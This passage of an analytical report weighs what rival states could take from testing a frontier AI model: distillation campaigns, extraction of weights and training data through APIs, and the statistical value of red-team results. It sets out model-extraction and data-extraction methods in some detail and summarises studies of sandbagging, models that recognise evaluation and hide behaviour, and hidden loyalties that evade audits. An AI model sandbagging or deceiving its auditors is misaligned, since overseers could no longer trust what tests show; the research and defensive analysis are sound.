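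Beijing didn't address any of these points. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the charges unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry didn't dispute the claims about particular companies or the routes they used, and that the companies had offered no known rebuttal by 10 September. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported on 18 September that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its models.

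Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters about Anthropic's letter in June, and had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times a day later. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said the whole industry uses distillation, and accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder.

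Some American companies also worry about a crackdown. In July the chip maker Nvidia published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. In it, the companies asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that a Chinese expert in intellectual property compliance thinks the American developers lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

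Anthropic's evidence that the campaigns took place looks fairly strong. Anthropic kept the records, named the companies and gave numbers they could have challenged, though their silence isn't proof. The numbers come only from Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and uses the campaigns to argue for them.

### How much did the copying help?

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. Size is weak evidence, because it shows how much the companies wanted the answers, not how much they gained from them. The online journal Just Security shares the agencies' view and argues that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the think tank SCSP, makes a longer case and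 presents the campaigns alongside the shrinking gap between the two countries' best models.

SCSP uses an index from Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, and that test scores can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

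The timing of those changes is weak evidence that distillation did not do much to close the gap. Most of the narrowing came before 2025, but the earliest known of the campaigns that the agencies describe began in late 2024, and the American lead grew during a year when such campaigns were under way. The evidence is weak because nobody knows how far behind the Chinese models would have been without distillation, and earlier copying may have gone unnoticed.

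Lambert thinks the effect was real but modest. He regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as a small experiment, probably by a small team, with a negligible effect on its next major model. He takes the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns more seriously. He estimates that the two companies got between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, the open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of similar data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. Using ten times as much would have been reasonable, so the campaigns were large enough to matter.

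Lambert thinks the difficulty is in using the answers. A new teacher's data sometimes makes the student worse, and the strongest teacher often isn't the best one. The OpenThoughts team, which built an open collection of worked answers, got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, but Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today*, that Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on it. Moonshot could have collected the data but got little out of it in time.

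Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect distillation to matter less than it used to. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the training software makes the successful ones more likely. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, attributes the largest recent gains to this stage. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, another model's answers are no substitute. Distilled examples only help it get started, and Millidge points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without them. If American companies cut off access, Chinese ones could pay human experts to write the examples, as Western developers already do, though this would cost more.

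Epoch AI also thinks that distilled data can't replace reinforcement learning, but it considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little computing power keep up. Lambert's explanation is that distillation saves them computing, which has nothing to do with secrets. American models use a lot of computing to produce their answers, and a company that can't buy enough chips can buy those answers instead. A test with a fixed quota of answers would provide very little of that benefit.

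Everyone in this dispute has some stake in it. Lambert and Millidge both train on other models' outputs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. A convincing answer would require a Chinese developer to train the same model twice, once with American models' answers and once without, and publish both results. Until then, Epoch's estimate of a severalfold saving is a reasonable working figure, though it is a weakly supported guess.

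### How many answers would a test produce?

Two public exercises from 2025 show how much text people produce when they attack a model. Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a version of Claude with new safeguards, and 339 people sent it about 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. The security company Gray Swan recorded 1.8 million attacks in a larger competition it ran against AI agents, which can use tools and act for a user.

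Converting everything to tokens allows a comparison with the campaigns. A chat response often runs to several hundred tokens and a refusal is shorter, so 1,000 tokens per exchange is a generous allowance for the two exercises. The campaigns were aimed at long reasoning and code, so the estimate for them is 10,000 tokens per exchange, the lower end of Lambert's range. The figure for DeepSeek's Qwen students comes from Epoch AI.

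| Source of answers | Exchanges or examples | Tokens (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiments by Allouah and colleagues | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Anthropic's jailbreak challenge | 300,000 | 300 million |
| DeepSeek's campaign | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Gray Swan's competition | 1.8 million | 1.8 billion |
| R1 answers used to train the Qwen students | 800,000 | 4 billion |
| Moonshot's campaign | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
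| MiniMax's campaign | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba's campaign | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

Alibaba's alleged operators would have needed about half a day to collect as many exchanges as Anthropic's whole challenge produced. Gray Swan's competition, which was open to anyone, produced about a seventieth as much text as MiniMax's campaign. Even if the competition's exchanges were ten times as long as assumed here, they would total 18 billion tokens, roughly what Lambert's team used for one stage of Olmo 3.

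A rival state would send fewer people. Participants in Anthropic's challenge sent about 80 messages an hour, so twenty experts working at that rate for two 40-hour weeks would send about 130,000. That is close to the number of exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign, but at 1,000 tokens each it is 130 million tokens, and DeepSeek used about thirty times as much to train its Qwen students. Testers who type their own prompts therefore can't collect enough for a general copy.

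By contrast, a single automated run of CAISI's cyber test, which has 285 challenges and allows up to a million tokens for each, could use 285 million tokens. Results vary between attempts, so testers have a legitimate reason to repeat each challenge. After fourteen runs they could have about 4 billion tokens, as much as DeepSeek's Qwen students trained on. The model's own writing would come to less than that, because some of the tokens would be output from tools and few challenges use the whole allowance. Even so, a host worried about copying should pay more attention to the testers' software than to the number of experts in the room.

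The number of different problems also matters. OpenThoughts 3 has 1.2 million worked answers to about 75,000 different questions, or 16 answers to each. Fourteen attempts at each of 285 challenges would give a student model plenty of text about very few problems, and it might learn those problems without learning much that applies to others.

### Are red-team prompts good training data?

The experiments and campaigns above used prompts chosen to get good answers, whereas red-teamers choose prompts to make the model fail. Most red-teaming transcripts should therefore be poor training data. Many end in a refusal, and a student model trained on those would mainly learn to refuse. Others repeat the same request, disguised in many different ways. When a jailbreak succeeds, the answer is sometimes vague or wrong, so the rival would need its own experts to check it before training on it.

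Cyberattack tests are the main exception. In these tests a model works as Mythos did, reading code, running programs and trying again when something fails. MiniMax and Moonshot went to great trouble to collect transcripts of Claude doing this kind of work. The results are also easy to check, since an exploit either works or it doesn't, so the rival could keep only the successful attempts. A few thousand of these transcripts would not reproduce Claude, but they could teach a capable student model how to begin tasks it had always failed, and reinforcement learning could then improve it further. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful in this situation, when a developer moves into a field where the Americans are far ahead.

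Tests for help with biological or chemical weapons would give a student model less to train on. Testers need only a modest number of detailed answers to see whether a model knows the subject, and no program can check whether a recipe works. A rival government might value the answers themselves, but it could use them without training a model, so this would be a leak of information rather than a way to copy the model.

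Testers who came to copy the model could mix distillation prompts in with the real tests, much as one network of resellers hid distillation among unrelated customers' requests. Some of the hardest prompts to detect would be questions that an honest tester would ask anyway. A safety researcher has good reasons to ask a model to explain the reasoning behind an answer, and DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for almost the same thing. Asking the model to grade another model's answers is also a sensible test, because developers use models to monitor other models. A grade can help train a rival model even if it is only one token long, so counting tokens understates this leak.

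Knowing who the testers were would give the host a big advantage that Anthropic lacked against the resellers. Anthropic had to connect thousands of accounts before it could see a pattern, but every prompt in a test would come from the same small group. The host could cap the number of answers and question requests that didn't fit the test, such as a pathogen team asking for 20,000 solutions to programming exercises. It could also hide or alter some of the model's working, though that might weaken the test.

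If a model is already on public sale, even a dishonest test would add little to what a rival can collect elsewhere. Resellers can supply more answers in a day than most tests would in a month, and a company can also buy records of other customers' conversations, which Martindale's report describes as hard to block. The test matters more when the host has kept the model private. Epoch AI notes that developers can protect their lead from distillation by reserving their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers. Inviting a rival's testers to use such a model would bypass that protection. If the model were Claude Mythos, a few thousand transcripts of successful attacks might be the rival's only transcripts from it.

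## Can a model's weights, design and training data be worked out from outside?

Someone who trains a student model on another model's answers gets some of that model's abilities but learns little about how its developer built it. Testers could also try to work out the model's weights, design or training data from its responses, and researchers have had some success with all three on commercial models. They have recovered the last layer of two old OpenAI models and nearly the full text of a few famous books, but nobody has published a way to recover a whole large language model by asking it questions.

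### From simple models to ChatGPT

Florian Tramèr and colleagues began the formal study of model extraction in 2016, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). They extracted simple models, such as decision trees and shallow neural networks, through the interfaces that companies sell to customers. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has ten weights and a constant, eleven well-chosen queries give eleven equations, which are easy to solve for the eleven unknowns.

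Later researchers extracted deeper networks by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output moved. This doesn't work on a language model, because its input consists of whole tokens and nobody can change a token by a tiny amount. Language models are also far larger and contain kinds of layer that the older methods can't handle. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore started from the other end and went after the last layer. (Nicholas Carlini later worked on Anthropic's assessment of Mythos.)

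### How the outputs reveal the width

A language model does its calculation in layers. By the time it reaches the last one, it has reduced the text so far to a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, and h is the model's width. The last layer turns this list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

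pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. The last layer is a grid of weights, W, with one row for each token and h columns. To get a token's logit, the software multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight in the token's row, and adds up the results. If g is the hidden state, the whole list of logits is:

z = W g

A model's vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while its width is only a few thousand. Each list of 100,000 logits is therefore computed from a few thousand numbers, so it can vary much less than its length suggests.

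The table gives a toy model's weights and its logits for three prompts. The model has a vocabulary of five and a width of two.

| Token | Weights in W | Prompt 1, hidden state (3, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden state (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| cat | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| ran | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| sat | −1, 1 | −2 | 1 | −3 |

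An outsider can see only the three columns of logits, not the weights or the hidden states. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the third. A fourth prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two columns, because mixing (3, 1) and (1, 2) in the right amounts can make any pair of numbers. Only two columns are independent, so the outsider can conclude that the width is two.

For a real model, put the logits from n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, and the hidden states side by side in a matrix H. Then:

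Q = W H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns, and Q can't have a higher rank than W, which has only h columns. All the model's output vectors therefore lie in an h-dimensional subspace, much as every point on a flat sheet of paper lies in a plane even though the room has three dimensions. As the outsider adds prompts, Q's rank rises to h and then stops. It would stop short of h only if W or H had a lower rank, which is very unlikely in a large model.

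Rounding errors make every new column look slightly independent, so the researchers looked for the point where the independent part suddenly became tiny. They estimated a width of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose actual width is 2,048, and 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose actual width is 768. They found that GPT-2 Small uses only 757 of its dimensions.

An outsider can also work out most of the last layer from the columns. In the toy case, the first two columns are W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix of hidden states. More generally, an outsider can recover W G but can't determine the h-by-h matrix G, because a model with weights W G and hidden states G⁻¹g would produce exactly the same logits.

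### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

No commercial interface returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias that developers use, for example, to keep a model to a fixed list of answers. Combining the two features let Carlini and colleagues compare every token with the most likely one and so rebuild the full list of logits, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five models available in January 2024.

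| Model | Width found | Queries to find it | Cost of the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

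OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The team recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, and it matched the real weights almost perfectly after they allowed for G. OpenAI asked the team not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who had discovered the method independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Their estimate cost under $1,000.

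A rival could use the width to guess a model's total size. Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B both have a width of 4,096, which might suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo had about seven billion parameters. The guess could be badly wrong if the model is a mixture of experts, as many now are. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token, so its total size can be many times what its width suggests.

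Almost all the weights remained unknown. The last layer of LLaMA 65B has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4% of the model. Carlini's team saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, because they aren't linear and the simple equations above don't apply to them.

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the team suggested was to stop customers using logit bias and log probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) notes that by autumn 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave out log probabilities, and only for a few models.

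### What is still possible

The 2025 paper also calculated the cost of learning more about the last layer. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before that layer, so all the hidden states lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits lie on a many-dimensional ellipse. The shape of the ellipse reveals much of what the earlier attack left unknown. Finlayson and colleagues recovered this shape for a model with one million parameters and a width of 64.

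The ellipse is much harder to recover from larger models, because the time needed to fit it grows with the sixth power of the model's width. Doubling the width makes the fitting take 64 times as long. The researchers estimated that the queries alone would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, and that the fitting would then take thousands of years. A state could afford $16 million. The fitting time is a stronger barrier, but the estimate is a rough extrapolation from the methods known in 2025, and a faster method might exist.

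An honest tester who knew the ellipse's shape could also use it to check whether a set of log probabilities came from the model the host claimed to be running, because each model has its own ellipse.

In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that an interface can leak logits even if it returns only the chosen token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic an outsider could learn only the differences between logits. But computers round their results, and they round large numbers more coarsely. In the standard 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers is twice as wide just above 32 as just below it. Two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 can therefore finish in a different order from two with logits of 29.875 and 27.875, even though both pairs differ by 2 and receive the same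 adjustments.

Chen and Gong could recover a pair of logits exactly, in at most 52 queries, by watching which token the model chose. The method worked on all 128 inputs they tried with a small Qwen model, in each of three widely used programs for running models. They also recovered the last layer of another small model, again up to an unknown G, from its choice of tokens alone. The attack needs logit bias, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token, and logits that stay the same from one query to the next.

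A host can block this attack by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before it adds any bias. In Chen and Gong's experiments, this removed every difference an outsider could have used. A host could also switch off logit bias for the testers. Red-teamers rarely need to adjust the scores of single tokens, so they would lose very little evidence.

Many interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which hides less than it appears to. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) proves that, if those probabilities are exact, an outsider is uncertain only about how the remaining probability is divided among the hidden tokens. If the top five tokens have a combined probability of 98%, only the division of the other 2% is unknown. This would help a rival more in imitating the model's behaviour than in finding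 its weights.

### Estimating size from speed, price and rare facts

A rival may care more about a model's total size than its width, because size largely determines how many chips the host needs to run it. Outsiders usually estimate size from speed and price. The chips have to read the weights from memory to produce each token, so a larger model is slower or needs more hardware, and its developer usually charges more. But speed also depends on the type of chip and how many requests it handles at once, and price also depends on how much profit the developer wants. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty in these estimates at a factor of two or more.

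Li instead estimates a model's size from how well it recalls rare facts. Better training can make a small model good at reasoning, but a model can't work out by reasoning when an obscure museum opened. It has to store the date, and experiments suggest that models can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and removed 89 ambiguous ones. Across 93 open models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are secret.

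To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. A range that contains the true size 90% of the time runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. That range may be too narrow, because Li calibrated the method on only two open models with more than one trillion parameters.

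Refusals distort the results too. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 trillion parameters, and for Opus 4.8 it was only 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model declining more questions. Testers who had a version that didn't refuse might get a better estimate.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's minimum size from how accurately it predicts the next word of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, and larger models predict them better. When Nikolić used the method to decide which of two open models was larger, its precision and recall were both about 90%. The method assumes that developers don't try to distort the answers, which may not be safe to assume of a rival state.

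These methods would require a test only if the model were unreleased. Even then, a rival couldn't use them to work out what the model cost to train, because that depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size.

### Books recovered from commercial models

A model has memorised a text if its weights encode that text, and researchers usually show this by getting the model to write the text out. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried this with thirteen books and four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

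Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about $120, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44, and 70.3% from Grok 3 for $8.16. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1 because it refused to continue after the first chapter. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first, but not the other two.

The Harry Potter result was unusually strong, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening. The long passages from older books are therefore very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

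The text of Harry Potter would be of little use to a rival, since the book is already on sale. But the rival would learn that the developer had trained on it, and might suspect that the developer had used a particular pirated collection that contains it. Because this method starts with a text the tester already has, it is better at confirming a suspected source than at finding an unknown one. However, an earlier attack on ChatGPT, by Milad Nasr and colleagues, produced training text that the researchers had not supplied, including one passage of over 4,000 characters.

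### Examples from the later stages of training

A rival would probably gain more from the examples used after the first stage of training, because developers choose them to improve particular skills. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered such examples from OLMo 2, an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. In these later stages, developers wrap each message in special markers that rarely appear in ordinary text. When the researchers gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn, it wrote a question and answered it.

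Many of these questions and answers were close copies of training examples, with a few numbers or words changed. Software that compares meaning found at least ten times as many matches as software that compares characters. The researchers then trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of the extracted examples, and another on a similar number of the originals. The model trained on extracted examples scored 78% on GSM8K, against 74% for the other, but 17% on MATH, against 21%. It did much worse on a test of following instructions, scoring 50% against 66%.

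The team also recovered questions that developers had used for reinforcement learning, and training on these gave most of the benefit of training on the originals. These results don't show what share of the original examples the team recovered, but a competitor would care more about whether the copies worked for training. The results also suggest that anyone who distils a model may be training partly on its developer's training examples.

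Barbero and colleagues note that the attack doesn't directly apply to closed models, because the provider adds the markers and users can't control them. Testers with the weights could use it. Testers with a programming interface that accepted raw text could perhaps use it too, but a host can avoid that risk by adding the markers itself.

### Why it is hard to tell whether a model has seen a text

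A membership inference test is used to determine whether a particular text was in the training set. The simplest tests check whether the model gives the text an unusually high probability. But a model also gives a high probability to predictable text it wasn't trained on, such as a standard legal notice. In the first stage of training, it may be trained on each document only once among many millions, which leaves little trace. These tests therefore often do no better than guessing.

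A stronger test corrects for text that is easy to predict by training many reference models, some with the document and some without it, and comparing them with the model under test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to see how well this works. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

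Under ordinary training conditions, the stronger test never reached 0.7, and on the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it scored 0.553. The score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained a small model twice on half the documents instead of once on all of them. Such repetition probably also explains why famous books, which appear in many places online, are easier to recover than an ordinary web page.

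Some earlier researchers reported scores of about 0.8, but they compared old documents with ones written after the model's training data ended. Hayes and colleagues point out that this undermines the results, because the tests may have been detecting differences between old and new text.

A rival couldn't realistically run the stronger test on a leading model, because it would have to train many similar models itself. Hiding the probabilities wouldn't make the weaker tests much worse. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses only the generated text and does about as well as advanced tests that use probabilities. Even older text-only tests work well on the data used to fine-tune a model, so a host that had fine-tuned its model on secret government documents would face a greater risk than one that had trained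 it only on web pages.

### Which secrets does each level of access expose?

Testers can't work out a developer's research methods from the model's answers, even though those methods shaped the model. A rival would need internal documents or staff to learn how the developer chose its data, which experiments failed, and how it keeps thousands of chips working together on one training run.

In the table, "demonstrated" means researchers have done it on a real model, and "plausible" means it seems possible from the published results.

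| Secret | Public chat | Programming interface | No safeguards, reasoning traces or fine-tuning | Weights | What still needs documents or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Plausible as a rough guess | Demonstrated, if the host allows logit bias | As for the programming interface | Demonstrated: testers can read it directly | Nothing |
| Full weights | No known method | Last layer only, demonstrated on old or small models | No known method beyond the last layer | Testers have them | Nothing |
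| Data sources | Plausible for famous texts | Demonstrated for some books | Plausible for more texts, with fewer refusals | Demonstrated for some texts | The full list, and how much of each source the developer used |
| Post-training recipe | Plausible in fragments | Plausible for some examples, if the interface accepts raw text | Plausible for some examples | Demonstrated for many examples | The order of the stages, the settings and the reasons for them |
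| Research methods | Needs documents or staff | Needs documents or staff | Needs documents or staff | Needs documents or staff | Nearly everything |

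## How much evidence does each level of access buy?

Each higher level of access exposes more of the host's secrets, so the host will want to know how much it improves the tester's evidence. Part of the answer comes from arithmetic, which limits what anyone can conclude from a model that keeps giving safe answers. The rest comes from experiments, mostly since 2025, in which researchers hid a behaviour in a model and gave investigators different kinds of access to look for it.

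### What a clean result can show

Suppose testers ask a model for help with a chemical weapon n times, and it never gives any. Let p be the chance that it helps on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a run becomes. Testers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is where:

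(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, testers can say that the model fails less than about once in a thousand attempts. To show that it fails less than once in a million, they need about three million failure-free attempts, which is nearly as many exchanges as Moonshot allegedly collected from Claude. A host would struggle to tell a test of that size from an attempt to copy the model.

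The twenty experts who could send 130,000 messages in a fortnight would lower the upper limit on how often the model helps to about one in 43,000 requests. At that rate, the model would help with about 23 of every million such requests, which is too many if they concern nerve gas.

The same clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, can be strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible models, one of which fails half as often as the other, and calculates how far a clean result should shift belief towards the safer one. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, a clean result favours the safer model by about 14 to 1 if the two models fail once in 100 and once in 200 attempts, but by only 1.3 to 1 if they fail once in 1,000 and once in 2,000.

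These figures assume a fixed list of prompts, and skilled red-teamers can learn much more from each attempt. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the result favours the safe model by 9 to 1. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence at the lower of the two failure rates above. But if the campaign would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence of safety. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and real testers could only learn their own by practising on models with known faults. Still, the principle should encourage a host, because a small expert test can provide as much evidence as a large automated one and leaves far fewer answers to train a student model on.

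### Getting more out of each query

Testers can also learn more from each query if the host gives them the probabilities behind the model's answers. A model that refuses a request may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying, and testers who see only its answers would have to repeat the request thousands of times to find that out. If they have the probabilities, they can instead write a harmful answer themselves and calculate how likely the model was to give it.

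Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures they had not yet seen. They calculated the chance of a harmful answer for each of several hundred requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to estimate the risk of the worst request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

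Output probabilities also let researchers recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, but that attack took millions of queries. A host could therefore give testers a few probabilities per query and cap queries in the thousands. The testers would reveal information too, since they have to show the host the harmful answer they want scored.

### Why a rival may not accept the arithmetic

The 3/n limit holds only if the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, and if the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Jones and colleagues also rely on the first assumption. A rival government has reason to doubt both. A terrorist may think of an approach that the testers didn't, and testers can't count rewordings of one request as independent attempts.

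As for the second assumption, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites growing evidence that capable models can recognise red-teaming and hold back bad behaviour during it. A dishonest host could deliberately train a model to do this, and the host would know which account the testers were using. Testers could not realistically make enough queries to find a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a long random password, because a random 128-bit password has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

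### Games with hidden behaviours

Researchers study this problem with auditing games. A red team trains a model to have a secret behaviour, and a blue team that doesn't know the secret tries to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an influential game in which the model's hidden aim was to please the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training.

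Three of the four blue teams discovered the aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting features, which are patterns in the model's internal calculations that researchers can link to particular ideas. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly failed under realistic conditions.

A later game comes closer to a test between rivals, because the red team was trying to fool the investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations studied sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The blue team, of three or four people, had the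 models' weights, but the rules barred it from training the models for the first 160 person-hours. It judged only one of the five models correctly, and announced that the only model fit for release was Cedar, one of the two that were sandbagging.

Cedar was convincing because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The red team had also given two of the honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which made the blue team suspicious of them. The blue team had a better tool, a probe, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. Its probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

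The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. It trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's scores rose so much that the team realised Cedar had been sandbagging. But the team ran out of time to try this method on every model and test, and it finished with only two correct judgements out of five, slightly worse than tossing a coin. When the researchers completed those trials after the game, training on one correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models.

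Training on a correct answer also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to a rival than it did to the blue team, because a rival mainly wants to know what the model can do, and a little training shows that in either case.

The game involved one blue team and very few models, so its scores are weak evidence of how often such methods work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

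### Does it help to look inside the model?

Results from 2026 suggest that reading a model's internal calculations helps less than its supporters hoped. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool.

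That tool only queried the target model. A second model wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. None of the tools that used the target's internals did as well, and one that pushed its internal state towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

Even the best tool had little advantage over chat on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The tool would also create a risk for the host, because an interface that accepts plain text might let testers recover some of the examples used in the later stages of training.

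*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested when internal access helps, using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions from each model and had to predict others. If a model explained its rule honestly, asking it worked at least as well as any method of looking inside. If it gave no explanation or a false one, the best internal methods, which measure how much each part of the input affects the decision, made the predictions three to five percentage points more accurate. A host that wants to deceive its rival would train its model to give false explanations, so internal access would help the rival's testers a little.

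Some behaviours are easier to detect with access to a model's internals. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method of changing models' internal states that often revealed substantial bias where query-based tests had found little.

Lamerton and Roger got a clearer result from training data. They trained models to favour one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Fixed sets of queries exposed the loyalty only when investigators already knew which politician to ask about, and then at most 17% of the time. The researchers also had another AI model rate how worrying each conversation was in samples of the training data. Between a third and about 70% of the conversations with the highest rating were ones the researchers had planted. The samples were small, and a careful developer might disguise such data, but investigators who found even one suspicious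 conversation would know where to look.

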